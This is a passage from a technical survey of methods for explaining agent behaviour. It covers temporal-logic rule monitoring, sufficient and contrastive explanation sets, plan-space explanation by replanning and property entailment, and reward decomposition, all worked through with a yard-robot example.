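The output for the "no mud" run is the same, although that robot has no duty to wipe. The outputs must match because the program reads everything below the whole rule from step 3, and the two runs are identical from there on. The other three rules don't distinguish the robots either, since they give the same output for both.

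On the "no wipe" run, the program reports that the robot broke Rule 3. But whichever step the user asks about, the program evaluates the implication inside "always" from step 0, when the robot was clean, and reports it as inactive. So the user learns that the robot broke the rule, but the implication inside it doesn't seem to apply.

The program would also miss the reason for the lane change on the close-traffic trip, because the rule behind it came into force at step 33 and the question is about step 34. Brindise and Langbort found the reason only by checking nearby steps by hand.

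### Why the Minecraft rules hide the problem

Four of the five Minecraft rules forbid one thing from happening before another, and the fifth is an "eventually" rule, so none has the form "always, if A then B". While a rule of either kind is still active, earlier steps add no separate requirement. At step 600, for example, the agent has no stone pickaxe and no cobblestone, so Rule 3 applies unchanged from that step on. The arguments of all five rules are labels or simple combinations of labels. Their truth depends on a single step, so evaluating them at the query step correctly shows what the agent has at that moment.

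An "always, if A then B" rule can leave a duty unfinished from an earlier step. At step 3 of the yard run, the robot has to obey Rule 3 from then on and also finish the duty that the mud triggered at step 2. The program restarts the implication at step 3, which keeps the general rule but drops the unfinished duty.

Some "always" rules don't have this problem because their conditions stay true for long enough. The drone's battery presumably stays low until the drone reaches the charger, so the condition is still true whenever a user asks about the trip there. The label "muddy" becomes false as soon as the robot steps back onto the grass, but a label for muddy *feet* would make the implication active at step 3 without any change to the program.

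Changing the labels is not always possible, but the program could also search for earlier triggers. For a rule G(A → B) and a query step t*, it would find every step s up to t* at which A holds and look up the status at t* of B read from s:

- If B is active, the duty that began at s is still in force, or is ending at t*.
- If B is inactive, that duty is over.
- If B is violated, the agent fails the duty at some point in the run.

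At step 3 of the recorded run, the search finds one trigger, at step 2, and reports that its duty is in force. It finds no trigger in the "no mud" run. In the "no wipe" run, it reports a failed duty that began at step 2. Unlike the global trigger heuristic, it would also find duties from a later patch of mud.

RSA stores the statuses that this search needs, so even at step 1000 of the Minecraft run the search would take only about a thousand lookups per rule. However, it would give wrong answers when the "then" part joins several requirements with "and", as in the drone's battery rule, unless someone splits the rule first. Formula progression, which *Live LTL Progress Tracking* describes as a running "to-do", would instead carry the unfinished duty forward from step 2.

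## Finding when a rule was decided and by which events

RSA doesn't show the step at which a broken rule became impossible to keep. To find that step, an observer has to judge the rule on the part of the run seen so far. To find the events responsible for the breach, the observer has to work out which parts of the record could have been different without changing the result.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

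A runtime monitor reads a trace one step at a time and gives a verdict on a rule after each step. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, describe a logic with three verdicts:

- **True:** the rule holds however the run continues.
- **False:** the rule fails however the run continues.
- **Undecided:** some continuations satisfy the rule and others violate it.

Two proposed requirements for monitors are impartiality, which means never giving a final verdict that a later step could overturn, and anticipation, which means giving the final verdict as soon as no later step could change it. RSA is not impartial in this sense, because its statuses can change when a recording gets longer.

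The trouble with three verdicts is that many useful rules stay undecided. Bauer and colleagues give the example "every request is eventually acknowledged". No finite record settles this rule if the system never stops, because an unanswered request may still get its answer and a new request may always arrive. They therefore split "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the rule would hold if the trace ended at the current step. For the yard rules, the four-valued verdicts are:

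| Rule | Run | Verdict as the run unfolds |
|---|---|---|
| 1: F outside | recorded | true from step 0 |
| 2: F inside → F washed | recorded | presumably true at 0 to 7, presumably false at 8 to 10, true from 11 |
| 3: G(muddy → (¬inside W wiped)) | recorded | presumably true at every step |
| 3: the same rule | no wipe | presumably true at 0 to 7, false from 8 |
| 4: G(¬impassable) | recorded | presumably true at every step |

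Rule 2 now gets a sensible verdict at step 9, where the robot is indoors and has not washed. In the "no wipe" run, the verdict on Rule 3 becomes false at step 8, when the robot goes through the door with muddy feet. Rule 4 never becomes finally true during the run, because the monitor allows for every sequence of labels, including those where the robot walks through the wall.

The word "presumably" is misleading because the verdict involves no forecast. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) makes this criticism using the example of a light that repeatedly switches on and off. The verdict on whether the light keeps coming back on depends only on whether it was on when the observation stopped. Similarly, in the yard, Rule 2 is "presumably false" at step 10 even if the observer has seen this robot wash after every previous run.

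Bauer and colleagues assume that the run continues forever, which doesn't suit a robot that stops. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, adapt the four verdicts to business processes, whose runs end. For example, the formula "there is a next step" is true at once if the run must continue, but only presumably false if the run may end now. They also show how to write a rule that depends on another rule's verdict. In the yard, such a rule could require someone to clean the floor once Rule 3 has become false.

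The observer at the window still can't tell from the verdicts what the robot has to do at step 3. Rule 3 is presumably true there whether or not the robot is muddy, because a muddy robot that stayed outside for the rest of the run would comply with the rule. The observer could see the unfinished duty from the verdict if the rule were G(muddy → F wiped), which requires a wipe. That rule is presumably false from step 2 to step 4 and presumably true again from step 5.

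### Rewriting a rule into what remains

Formula progression tracks what a rule still requires by replacing it, after each step, with a formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum, 2010) describes how planners use it to test partial plans. If the formula becomes "true", the plan has met its goal. If it becomes "false", the planner can abandon the plan because no further actions could satisfy the goal.

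The rewriting works operator by operator. In the table, φ′ is the result of progressing φ through the current step.

| Formula | What remains if more steps follow | What remains if this is the last step |
|---|---|---|
| label p | true if p holds at this step, otherwise false | the same |
| X φ | φ | false |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ | φ′ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ | φ′ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) | ψ′ |
| φ W ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ W ψ)) | ψ′ ∨ φ′ |

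For "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", the program progresses each part and joins the results with the same connective.

R stands for Rule 3 and D for its "then" part, ¬inside W wiped. At steps 0 and 1 the robot is not in mud, so the implication is true and only R remains. At step 2 the robot is in mud, so the program must also progress D. The robot has not wiped but is outside, so D remains and the formula becomes D ∧ R. At step 5 "wiped" is true, so D becomes "true" and only R remains.

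| After step | Recorded run | No mud | No wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | R | R | R |
| 2, 3 or 4 | D ∧ R | R | D ∧ R |
| 5, 6 or 7 | R | R | D ∧ R |
| 8 to 10 | R | R | false |

This separates the two robots on the grass at step 3, using only the steps the observer has already seen. Progression also depends less than RSA on how the rule is written. RSA gives the equivalent formulas G ¬impassable and ¬F impassable different statuses, but progressing them always leaves two equivalent formulas, because each must be true of exactly the same continuations.

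Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, turn progression into a monitor with four verdicts for runs that end. Their program does the following at each step:

1. It progresses the formula twice, once as if this were the last step and once as if more steps follow.
2. If the "last step" version is true, the rule holds so far. The program then checks whether any continuation could violate what remains. If one could, the verdict is presumably true, and otherwise it is true.
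3. If the "last step" version is false, the program checks whether any continuation could satisfy what remains. If one could, the verdict is presumably false, and otherwise it is false.

The check on continuations lets the monitor detect a breach before anything obviously wrong has happened. In one example, a number must increase at every step and must equal 2 at some point. If it jumps from 0 to 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied, though the remaining formula doesn't look false.

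Progression can require a lot of computation. Bauer and Haslum note that each step may double the size of the formula, and that for some rules exponential growth is unavoidable even if the program simplifies the formula each time. Rule 3 doesn't have this problem. If the robot steps in more mud before wiping, progression adds a second copy of D, which the program can delete.

The usual alternative is to build a finite automaton from the rule in advance. Rule 3 needs only three states, for "no duty", "duty in force" and "rule broken", and each new observation requires only one state transition. But the automaton for a complicated rule can be enormous. In tests without arithmetic, the progression monitor of Winkler and colleagues handled 18% more benchmarks than their automaton monitor, which ran out of time on large formulas. On benchmarks both could handle, the automaton was about twice as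 fast. Run in parallel, the two monitors handled about 30% more benchmarks than the automaton alone.

The main drawback of progression for explaining an agent is that it keeps no record of past events. At step 3 the formula D ∧ R shows that a duty is in force but not that it began at step 2. After step 5 the recorded run has the same formula as the "no mud" run, so a user who asks at step 6 whether the robot has wiped off any mud gets no answer.

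### Tracking every part of a rule during a run

Brindise's dissertation also presents a method for tracking progress during a run, and *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, by Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, gives the full algorithm. They avoid progression because it compresses everything that remains into one formula and hides how the agent met the rule. Their program instead keeps a value for each part of the rule, evaluated from each step so far. A value is true or false if the program has established that no continuation of the run can change it, and open otherwise.

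At step 3 of the recorded run, the implication muddy → (¬inside W wiped) is true from starting steps 0, 1 and 3, where the robot is not in mud. It is open from step 2, because the robot was in mud then and has neither wiped nor gone in. The open value shows that a duty is in force and that it began at step 2. This value becomes true at step 5. In the "no mud" run, the implication is true from every starting step, so the values at step 3 distinguish the two robots.

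The "no wipe" run exposes a weakness in the published algorithm. When the robot goes in at step 8, the duty from step 2 has definitely failed. But the module for "until" and "weak until" sets only the value for starting step 8 to false and leaves the values for earlier starting steps open. Rule 3 therefore stays open until the run ends, when a final check fills in all the remaining values. The paper's correctness theorem permits this, because it allows "open" even where the answer is already certain, but a user who relied on the program would learn of the breach three steps late. A simple remedy seems to be for the module to also set the values for earlier starting steps that were still waiting for a wipe to false, just as it already sets them to true when a wipe arrives.

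The paper also merges repeated values to form a signature, so that 0, 0, 1 becomes 0, 1. Developers can then compare runs without regard to exact timing. For Rule 3, a robot that reached the mat at step 7 would have the same signature as the recorded robot, which reached it at step 5.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to collect two keys, and the signature after the first key shows which one it collected. But merging each list of values separately loses some information about the order of collection. If each key's label holds only at the step where the agent picks it up, and the run continues after the second key, both orders end with the same signature. Developers would have to save earlier signatures to tell the two orders apart.

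The amount of computation grows at most with the square of the run's length and doubles with each level of the rule's tree. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik have not yet tested the method in detail. They propose it mainly for training, where a developer could reward an agent for producing new combinations of values, to encourage it to find different ways of doing a task.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

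A monitor detects that Rule 3 fails at step 8 of the "no wipe" run, but going through the door breaks the rule only because of what happened earlier. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) provides two ways to identify the events responsible. Both treat the trace as a list of observations, each recording whether a label holds at a given step. The yard run has 6 × 12 = 72 observations, such as "muddy at 2" and "not wiped at 5".

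An abductive explanation is a set of observations that guarantees the verdict no matter how the other observations change. A contrastive explanation is a set of observations whose change would reverse the verdict while all the others stay the same. Both kinds must be minimal, meaning that no observation in the set is superfluous, but they need not be the smallest sets of their kind. The names "sufficient set" and "contrastive set" are easier to remember.

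To find the sufficient sets for the "no wipe" run, consider what it takes to break Rule 3. The robot must be in mud at some step, be inside at the same step or later, and not wipe at any step from the mud to that point. The robot is in mud only at step 2 and inside at steps 8 to 11, which gives four sufficient sets:

| Sufficient set | Observations |
|---|---|
| muddy at 2, not wiped at 2 to 8, inside at 8 | 9 |
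| muddy at 2, not wiped at 2 to 9, inside at 9 | 10 |
| muddy at 2, not wiped at 2 to 10, inside at 10 | 11 |
| muddy at 2, not wiped at 2 to 11, inside at 11 | 12 |

The first set is the natural explanation. The other three are odd but correct, because a robot that was inside at step 9 without having wiped would have broken the rule no matter where it was at step 8.

There are twelve contrastive sets:

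| Change that would make Rule 3 hold | Sets | Observations in each |
|---|---|---|
| no mud at 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a wipe at any one of steps 2 to 8 | 7 | 1 |
| not inside at 8, and a wipe at 9 | 1 | 2 |
| not inside at 8 or 9, and a wipe at 10 | 1 | 3 |
| not inside at 8, 9 or 10, and a wipe at 11 | 1 | 4 |
| not inside at 8, 9, 10 or 11 | 1 | 4 |

"Inside at 8" is not a contrastive set by itself, because the robot would still be inside at step 9 with muddy feet if only that observation changed. Changing the event that makes the monitor's verdict false would therefore not have been enough to prevent the violation.

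### Checking the sets against each other

The two kinds of set determine each other through hitting-set duality. A set "hits" another if they share at least one member. Every sufficient set is a minimal set that hits all the contrastive sets, and vice versa. This is partly because, if a sufficient set missed a contrastive set, changing the observations in the contrastive set could reverse the verdict without touching the locked observations that are supposed to guarantee it.

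We can use duality to check the number of sufficient sets for the yard. Eight of the contrastive sets contain a single observation, so every sufficient set must include those eight observations, which are "muddy at 2" and "not wiped" at steps 2 to 8. That leaves four contrastive sets to hit. Adding "inside at 8" hits all four and completes the first sufficient set. Without "inside at 8", the set needs "not wiped at 9" to hit the contrastive set that has a wipe at step 9, and "inside at 9" then hits the rest and completes the second. Leaving out "inside at 9" as well leads to the third and fourth sufficient sets in the same way. No other choices remain, so there are exactly four sufficient sets.

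The same approach can explain why a rule holds, and here it shows whether the wipe mattered. Changing "wiped at 5" alone makes Rule 3 fail in the recorded run but not in the "no mud" run, where the robot has nothing to wipe off. Every sufficient set for the recorded run includes the wipe at step 5, whereas the absence of mud at all twelve steps is a sufficient set for the "no mud" run.

Some of the changes make no physical sense, because Fionda and colleagues let each label change independently. The yard has no mat at step 2, and a robot that was on the grass at step 7 and crossing the floor at step 9 must have gone through the door in between. The sets therefore describe what the rule permits rather than what the robot could have done. The alternative runs must also all be the same length as the original. In one of their examples, a delivery agent has to charge at the step after its battery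 runs low, and the battery is low at the last step of the run. That single observation is a sufficient set, because the run has no next step at which the agent could charge.

### Computing the sets on real records

A simple program can find one sufficient set by elimination. It starts with every observation locked, unlocks them one at a time, and locks an observation again if the verdict is no longer guaranteed without it. Rule 3 mentions only three labels, so this takes 36 checks. The result depends on the order in which the observations are unlocked. Working backwards from step 11 gives the nine observations that end with "inside at 8", while working forwards from step 0 gives the twelve that end with "inside at 11". A program that reports only one explanation may easily report the longer one.

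Each check can be hard, because the number of ways to change the unlocked observations grows exponentially with how many there are. Fionda and colleagues prove that testing whether a set of observations guarantees a violation is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. They use a solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming for search problems. The solver looks for a trace that agrees with the locked observations and satisfies the rule. If no such trace exists, the locked observations guarantee the violation, and the program can shrink them to a sufficient set. If one exists, the program can shrink the unlocked observations to a contrastive set. The program repeats this with different selections of locked observations until it has found every set of both kinds.

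They tested the program on six real event logs, five from a 2020 business process challenge and one about patients with sepsis. For each log they learned a set of rules from the data, joined them into one formula, and asked why each distinct trace satisfied or violated it. They removed the problems whose formula no trace could satisfy, which left 3,422.

Given ten seconds per problem, the program found every explanation for about 30% of the problems. On average, it found the first sufficient set in 0.09 seconds and the first contrastive set in about one second. In 155 of the unfinished cases, it found no contrastive set. These results are good enough for someone who wants one explanation quickly, but less so for someone who wants to be sure that no simpler one exists.

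Even the complete results would be hard to read. Among the sepsis cases that finished, the median case had 24 sufficient sets and 50 contrastive sets. Sufficient sets had a median of four to six observations, depending on the log, and contrastive sets had a median of 12 to 20. Someone would have to choose which sets to show, and the smallest set may not be the best explanation. In the yard, "no mud at 2" and "a wipe at 2" both involve one change, but only the first is very useful to a person.

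Fionda and colleagues prove that the contrastive sets are also the same as the minimal causes of violation that Meng and Alrajeh defined in 2025. Meng and Alrajeh's program tries candidate causes in order of size. On artificial problems with N broken rules, where either of two changes could repair each rule, it ran out of time beyond N = 4. The new program found all the contrastive sets up to N = 12, where there are 4,096 of them.

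### Three answers to "when was the rule broken?"

The methods give three different answers for the "no wipe" run:

| Method | When Rule 3 was broken | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, whole rule read from step 0 | every step from 0 to 11 | the run as a whole breaks the rule |
| RSA, implication read from each step in turn | step 2 | the duty that the robot failed began here |
| a monitor that anticipates, or progression | step 8 | from here on, nothing could save the rule |

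Step 8 is closest to what people usually mean by breaking a rule, and it is probably the best default answer. An inspector who wants to know how the problem arose needs step 2 as well. "Every step" is the least useful answer because it contains no information about time.

Someone who wants to prevent the next breach may care more about the steps in between. From step 3 to step 7, the robot was out of the mud, still had muddy feet and could have avoided breaking the rule. Progression marks this period by keeping D in the formula, and the contrastive sets show that a single wipe at any of these steps would have prevented the breach.

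### Why the robot didn't wipe

None of this explains why the robot didn't wipe. A faulty sensor may have failed to detect the mud, the mat may have been missing, or the robot's policy may have favoured a shorter route. If each of these causes produced the same trace, the verdict at step 8, the four sufficient sets and the twelve contrastive sets would also be the same. "A wipe at 5 would have made the rule hold" describes only the rule and the record, so it doesn't imply that moving the mat or repairing the sensor would have made the robot wipe.

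A monitor can reveal slightly more about the agent's reasons if it also has the agent's plan. *RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) translates the conditions that a plan relies on into rules that a monitor checks during the run. In the paper's example, a rover plans a route past tanks of radioactive material that avoids squares with high radiation, but the radiation may change after it makes the plan. If the rover then moves onto a square that has become dangerous, the monitor reports that one of the plan's assumptions has failed. This would help distinguish a robot whose information was out of date from one that planned to break the rule, but it wouldn't explain why the planner chose that route over another.

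## Explaining why the agent took this action and not another

To explain why the yard robot walked into the mud at step 2, someone needs to know what else it could have done and what the alternatives would have cost.

Suppose the mud lies across the shortest route to the sink, and going around it takes two extra moves. The recorded run takes 11 moves, so the shortest run that avoids the mud takes 13. (The "no mud" run then belongs to a yard without that patch.)

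### Replanning with the user's alternative

Krarup and colleagues answer "why A rather than B?" by making the planner produce a plan that contains B. Their program turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the planning model, runs the same planner again and shows the user both plans. In the yard example, "why did the robot step in the mud?" becomes the constraint "never step in the mud". The planner then returns a 13-move plan, which shows the user that stepping in the mud saved two moves.

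An ordinary planner accepts only a planning model, so the program has to write the constraint into the model, a step known as compilation. To forbid an action, the program adds the fact "not done yet", which is true at the start and required by the goal. It then changes the action so that doing it makes the fact false. Any plan that contains the action therefore fails to reach the goal.

The table gives the seven types of question this method covers and how often people asked each type in the 168-question study described earlier.

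| Question | Times asked | How the constraint works |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan use A? | 75 | A makes a fact false that the goal requires |
| Why A in this state, and not B? | 35 | keep the plan up to A, do B instead, and replan from there |
| Why doesn't the plan use A? | 17 | A makes a new fact true, and the goal requires it |
| Why is A before B, and not after (or the reverse)? | 10 | whichever action should come second needs a fact that the first makes true |
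| Why is A outside this time window? | 6 | A needs a fact that is true only during the window |
| Why is A at this time, and not earlier or later by some amount? | 6 | A can happen only in the new window, and the goal requires it |
| Why isn't A in this time window? | 2 | the goal requires A at least once in the window |

The paper's main example is a warehouse with six shelves and two robots, Tom and Jerry. The robots must take pallet 1 to shelf 6 and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. Only one robot fits at each shelf. In the original plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then moves to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets. The plan takes 20.003 time units.

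A user might ask why Tom moves to shelf 2 when its work is already done. If that move is forbidden, the planner finds a plan that takes 23.502 units. In this plan, Tom blocks shelf 1, so Tom has to go back to shelf 6 and fetch pallet 2 itself. Moving to shelf 2 in the original plan clears the way for Jerry.

### When the second plan is a poor answer

The planner only has to satisfy the constraint as written, which may not be what the user meant. In one example, a user asks why Jerry unloads pallet 1 before pallet 2 rather than after it. The new plan takes 27.503 units, but Tom delivers pallet 1 and Jerry never unloads it, so the user still doesn't know what would happen if Jerry delivered the pallets in the opposite order. The user can add another constraint and ask again. Krarup and colleagues point out that enough constraints can single out any valid plan.

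The planner can also include the user's action without using it. If the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan has him set it up for no reason and takes 23.004 units. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, requiring the action to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and immediately pick it up again, which raised the total to 29.003 units. They acknowledge that the plan would still work without this detour.

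Some differences between the two plans may have nothing to do with the question. Hoffmann and Magazzeni (2019), in *Explainable AI Planning (XAIP)*, note that arbitrary decisions in the planner's search can affect many aspects of the new plan. The 13-move plan for the yard might also take a different path across the floor, and the user couldn't tell from one plan whether avoiding the mud required that change.

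Sometimes action B makes the goal unreachable. If Tom loads pallet 2 instead of setting up shelf 6, both robots are carrying pallets and no shelf is ready. Neither robot can then unload or set up a shelf, so no plan reaches the goal. "B leads to a dead end" is a good answer here, but it applies only to that point in the plan. When the user asks more generally why Tom doesn't load pallet 2, the planner finds a plan where Tom loads it later.

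Krarup and colleagues don't try to explain why a constrained problem has no solution, but Chakraborti and colleagues describe methods that do. One finds a small change that would make the problem solvable and reports it as an "excuse". For Tom, an excuse could be that loading pallet 2 would have worked if shelf 1 had already been ready.

### How well replanning works

In a test with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 benchmark problems, the planner had three minutes per question, or six for one of the problems. The constraints rarely slowed it down much, and the median increase in planning time was under four seconds for every problem. The planner found no plan in time for 86 questions, and in those cases the user would not know whether B was impossible or just hard to plan for.

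On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the original. In those cases, the correct answer to "why A rather than B?" is that the planner missed a better option. An explanation that only justified the original plan would hide this useful information.

Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 people to use the program on the warehouse plan. Everyone saw the alternative plans, but only half saw the costs and differences highlighted. That half gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others. This is evidence for highlighting this information, but not for replanning itself, because both groups had it. Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind the chosen actions.

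Replanning can't fully explain why the planner chose action A rather than action B. It shows what a plan with B would cost according to the model, but not whether the planner ever considered B. Krarup and colleagues say that their explanations don't directly address questions about the planning process. Someone debugging the planner would need a different kind of explanation, such as a display of its search tree.

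### Systems that change continuously

Sarwar extends replanning to hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices with continuous change. He and his colleagues first published the framework in 2020, and his thesis gives a fuller account. In one example, a car must cover at least 30 units of distance and stop within 50 units of time. The planner chooses when to change the acceleration, which can be −1, 0 or 1, while speed and distance change continuously. Its plan is to accelerate at time 0, hold a steady speed from time 1, brake from time 31 and stop at time 32.

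Four of Sarwar's eight question types have no direct counterpart in the table above: why the plan doesn't take less time, why it doesn't have fewer actions, why it doesn't use a given action less often, and why it contains a particular sequence of actions. The first is worth asking about the car, because it would arrive in about 11 time units instead of 32 if it accelerated for half the distance and braked for the other half.

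Sarwar also considers replacing the first "decelerate" with a second "accelerate". Under the original model this is impossible, because the acceleration is already at its limit of 1. However, the code printed in the thesis leaves this limit out of the replacement action, so a planner could return a plan that the car can't follow. Krarup and colleagues guard against such mistakes by checking every new plan against the original model.

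Impossible alternatives are harder to recognise in hybrid systems because planning for them is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. When a planner returns nothing, a plan may still exist. Sarwar therefore uses a verification tool to look for a proof that no plan exists within a fixed bound. Such a proof gives the user a more definite answer than a timeout, but does not rule out plans beyond the bound.

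### What every alternative must give up

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, look for what all plans with the user's property have in common, rather than relying on a single alternative plan. A plan property is a statement that is true or false of a whole plan, such as "package 1 arrives". One property entails another if every plan with the first also has the second.

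They apply this to tasks where the agent can't achieve all its goals within a budget. For example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of its three packages, but not all three. If the user asks why the plan leaves out package 0, the answer is that delivering it would mean leaving out package 1 or package 2. With 16 units of fuel, the truck could deliver all three.

In the yard, the properties could include "never muddy" and "washed by step 11", but no plan has both. If the user asks why the robot didn't avoid the mud, the answer is that it would then have washed later than step 11. This is true of every route that avoids the mud, so the answer doesn't depend on the planner's arbitrary choices.

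### One computation for both scopes

Eifler and colleagues offer a local explanation, which answers one question of the form "why not this property?", and a global explanation, which shows all the dependencies between properties. Both come from the minimal unsolvable sets of goals. A set is unsolvable if no plan achieves all of its goals, and minimal if removing any one goal makes the rest achievable. The three packages form one such set.

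A simple search finds these sets. The program uses a planner to check whether all the goals can be achieved together. If they can't, it removes one goal at a time and tests each smaller set, then does the same with any set that is still unsolvable. An unsolvable set is minimal if every smaller set within it is solvable. Another version of the search starts with no goals and adds them one at a time.

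One of their examples is an elevator problem with four passengers, here called A, B, C and D, and too small a budget to carry them all. The minimal unsolvable sets are {A, B, D}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {C, D}, and these make up the global explanation. To answer a question about one passenger, remove that passenger from every set and then discard any set that contains another:

| Question | Remaining sets | Answer |
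|---|---|---|
| Why not take A? | {C}, {B, D} | C would have to stay, and so would B or D |
| Why not take C? | {A}, {B}, {D} | nobody else could travel |
| Why not take D? | {C}, {A, B} | C would have to stay, and so would A or B |

The paper gives "I can't transport anybody else" as the answer for D, but the sets show that it is the answer for C. The mix-up may have happened because D is labelled p3 and C is labelled goal 3.

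Here the global explanation already contains the local answers, so the two can't contradict each other. Few methods connect local and global explanations this closely. Rule summaries and rule statuses, for example, come from separate computations. However, the global explanation covers all plans for one task, so it describes what is possible rather than how the agent usually behaves.

A user with only one question doesn't need the full computation. The program can make the goals in the question compulsory and search only the others. Ten goals give up to 1,024 sets to test, but if the question fixes five of the goals, at most 32 sets remain.

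### Limits of plan-property entailment

Eifler and colleagues tested the global version on 1,517 benchmark tasks, with a 30-minute limit per task. They set the budget at 25%, 50% or 75% of the lowest known cost of achieving every goal. The best version of the search found all the minimal sets for 1,026 tasks with the smallest budget and 580 with the largest. A planner that only looked for the best plan solved 1,088 and 705, so the full explanation was not much harder to compute than the best plan.

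The list of sets was often short, but one task had 3,060 sets. Even a short list can miss the obvious summary. In a card game with four suits, the minimal sets were the four possible groups of three suits. Eifler and colleagues point out that a person would say that only two suits can be finished.

The method considers only the properties that someone has listed. If "washed by step 11" were not on the list for the yard, the program might find no conflict with "never muddy", and the user could wrongly conclude that the robot had no reason to enter the mud. The method also doesn't explain why two properties conflict. The user learns that the truck can't deliver all three packages, but has to work out that fuel is the reason.

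The later paper *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, presents faster algorithms and allows a wider range of properties by supporting those written in LTL. A user could therefore ask what the yard robot would have to give up to follow one of the four rules.

Entailment works well for explaining why a request is impossible. If no plan has the requested property, that property forms a minimal unsolvable set by itself. If it conflicts with other demands, the sets show which ones. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes a tool where users add demands step by step. When the task becomes unsolvable, the tool can limit the conflicts it shows to those involving the latest demands, so the user can see which of those demands to reconsider.

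Like replanning, this method explains the constraints on the agent rather than its reasoning. The truck's planner may never have compared package 0 with the others.

### Splitting an agent's expected reward

A reinforcement learning agent often chooses actions by their Q-values, Q(s, a), which estimate total future reward. One number can show that the agent preferred an action, but not what it liked about it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain choices by splitting the reward into meaningful parts, such as speed and safety. The Q-value is then a sum over the parts c:

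Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the yard robot is a learned agent with three reward parts. It loses 1 point for each move, 0.25 points of battery for each move and 1 point for stepping in mud. At step 1, it can walk into the mud and reach the sink in 10 moves, or go around and take 12. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, its values should be:

| Reward part | Into the mud | Around the mud | Difference |
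|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −10 | −12 | +2 |
| Battery | −2.5 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Cleanliness | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | −13.5 | −15 | +1.5 |

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the last column, without its total, a reward difference explanation. The robot chose the mud because the time and battery it saved were worth more than staying clean.

When there are many parts, the full column may be too long to read. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps just enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. In the yard, the time saved adds 2 points and the only disadvantage subtracts 1, so the explanation can leave out the battery. It becomes "going through the mud saves time, and that matters more than the dirt".

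Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied reward decomposition to a simulated driving agent with separate rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. The agent's neural network has shared lower layers and a separate output for each reward. Each output gives a value for every action, and the agent adds up each action's values and picks the action with the highest total.

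They also found that the rewards alone can be a poor guide to an agent's priorities. Their Pacman agent received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. It still concentrated on normal pills, because there were so many of them. The Q-values can show this because they add up all the expected rewards. In user studies, they helped people to identify the agents' priorities.

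### How closely the parts match the decision

Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition represents the agent's decision model faithfully because the parts are built into the agent during training. A method that analyses a finished network may misrepresent how the agent decides. Reward decomposition also has this advantage over the planning methods. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the way around the mud takes four extra moves. Its Q-values would show the four extra moves that it acted on, whereas replanning with a correct map would show two.

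Septon and colleagues update each output individually. If each output is trained as though the agent will later act only to maximise that output's part of the reward, the values may describe futures that can't all happen. For example, the robot's time value could be based on later cutting through the yard's other patch of mud, while its cleanliness value is based on going around it. Each value would look reasonable on its own, but their sum would be too high.

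The explanation depends on how the designer divides the reward. A designer who combined time and battery into a single "efficiency" term would get a shorter explanation of the same choice. The parts of the reward also do not explain the agent's expectations. Milani and colleagues say that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them.

A Q-value also doesn't show when outcomes will happen. A value of −3 for the battery could mean a steady drain or one large drop near the end. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses this by explaining an action through the outcomes the agent can expect over time.

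Of the methods, reward decomposition handles an impossible B worst. The driving network gives a value to every action in every state, so it presumably rates a move to the left even when the car is already in the leftmost lane. Users would see a normal-looking comparison with an action the car can't carry out. They also can't ask about a whole alternative route, because each Q-value covers one action followed by the agent's usual behaviour.

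### What each method needs access to

| Method | What it needs | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | a planning model, the original plan and a planner | what B would have led to in one alternative plan |
| Plan-property entailment | a planning model, a list of properties and many runs of a planner | what every plan with B has to give up |
| Reward decomposition | a reward split into parts before training, and the trained agent's Q-values | what the agent expected from each action |

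None of these methods works from recordings alone. An outside observer could write a planning model of the yard and use either of the first two, even if the robot is a trained network. The result would show whether walking through the mud was sensible according to the observer's model, but it would show the robot's own reason only if the robot's understanding of the yard and its goals matched those in the model.

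Reward decomposition is harder to add to an existing agent. An agent that learned from a single reward number has no separate values for each part of the reward to inspect, and training a new agent that has them would explain only the new agent. Someone who can run the original agent and knows what makes up its reward could estimate these values afterwards. But the estimates would describe what usually follows the agent's actions, not the numbers it used to choose them.

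Some agents that do have separate parts have a similar gap. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, where one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. Designers can use the separate estimates to find out why training went wrong, but the estimates explain a choice less directly, because the component that makes them isn't the one that chooses.

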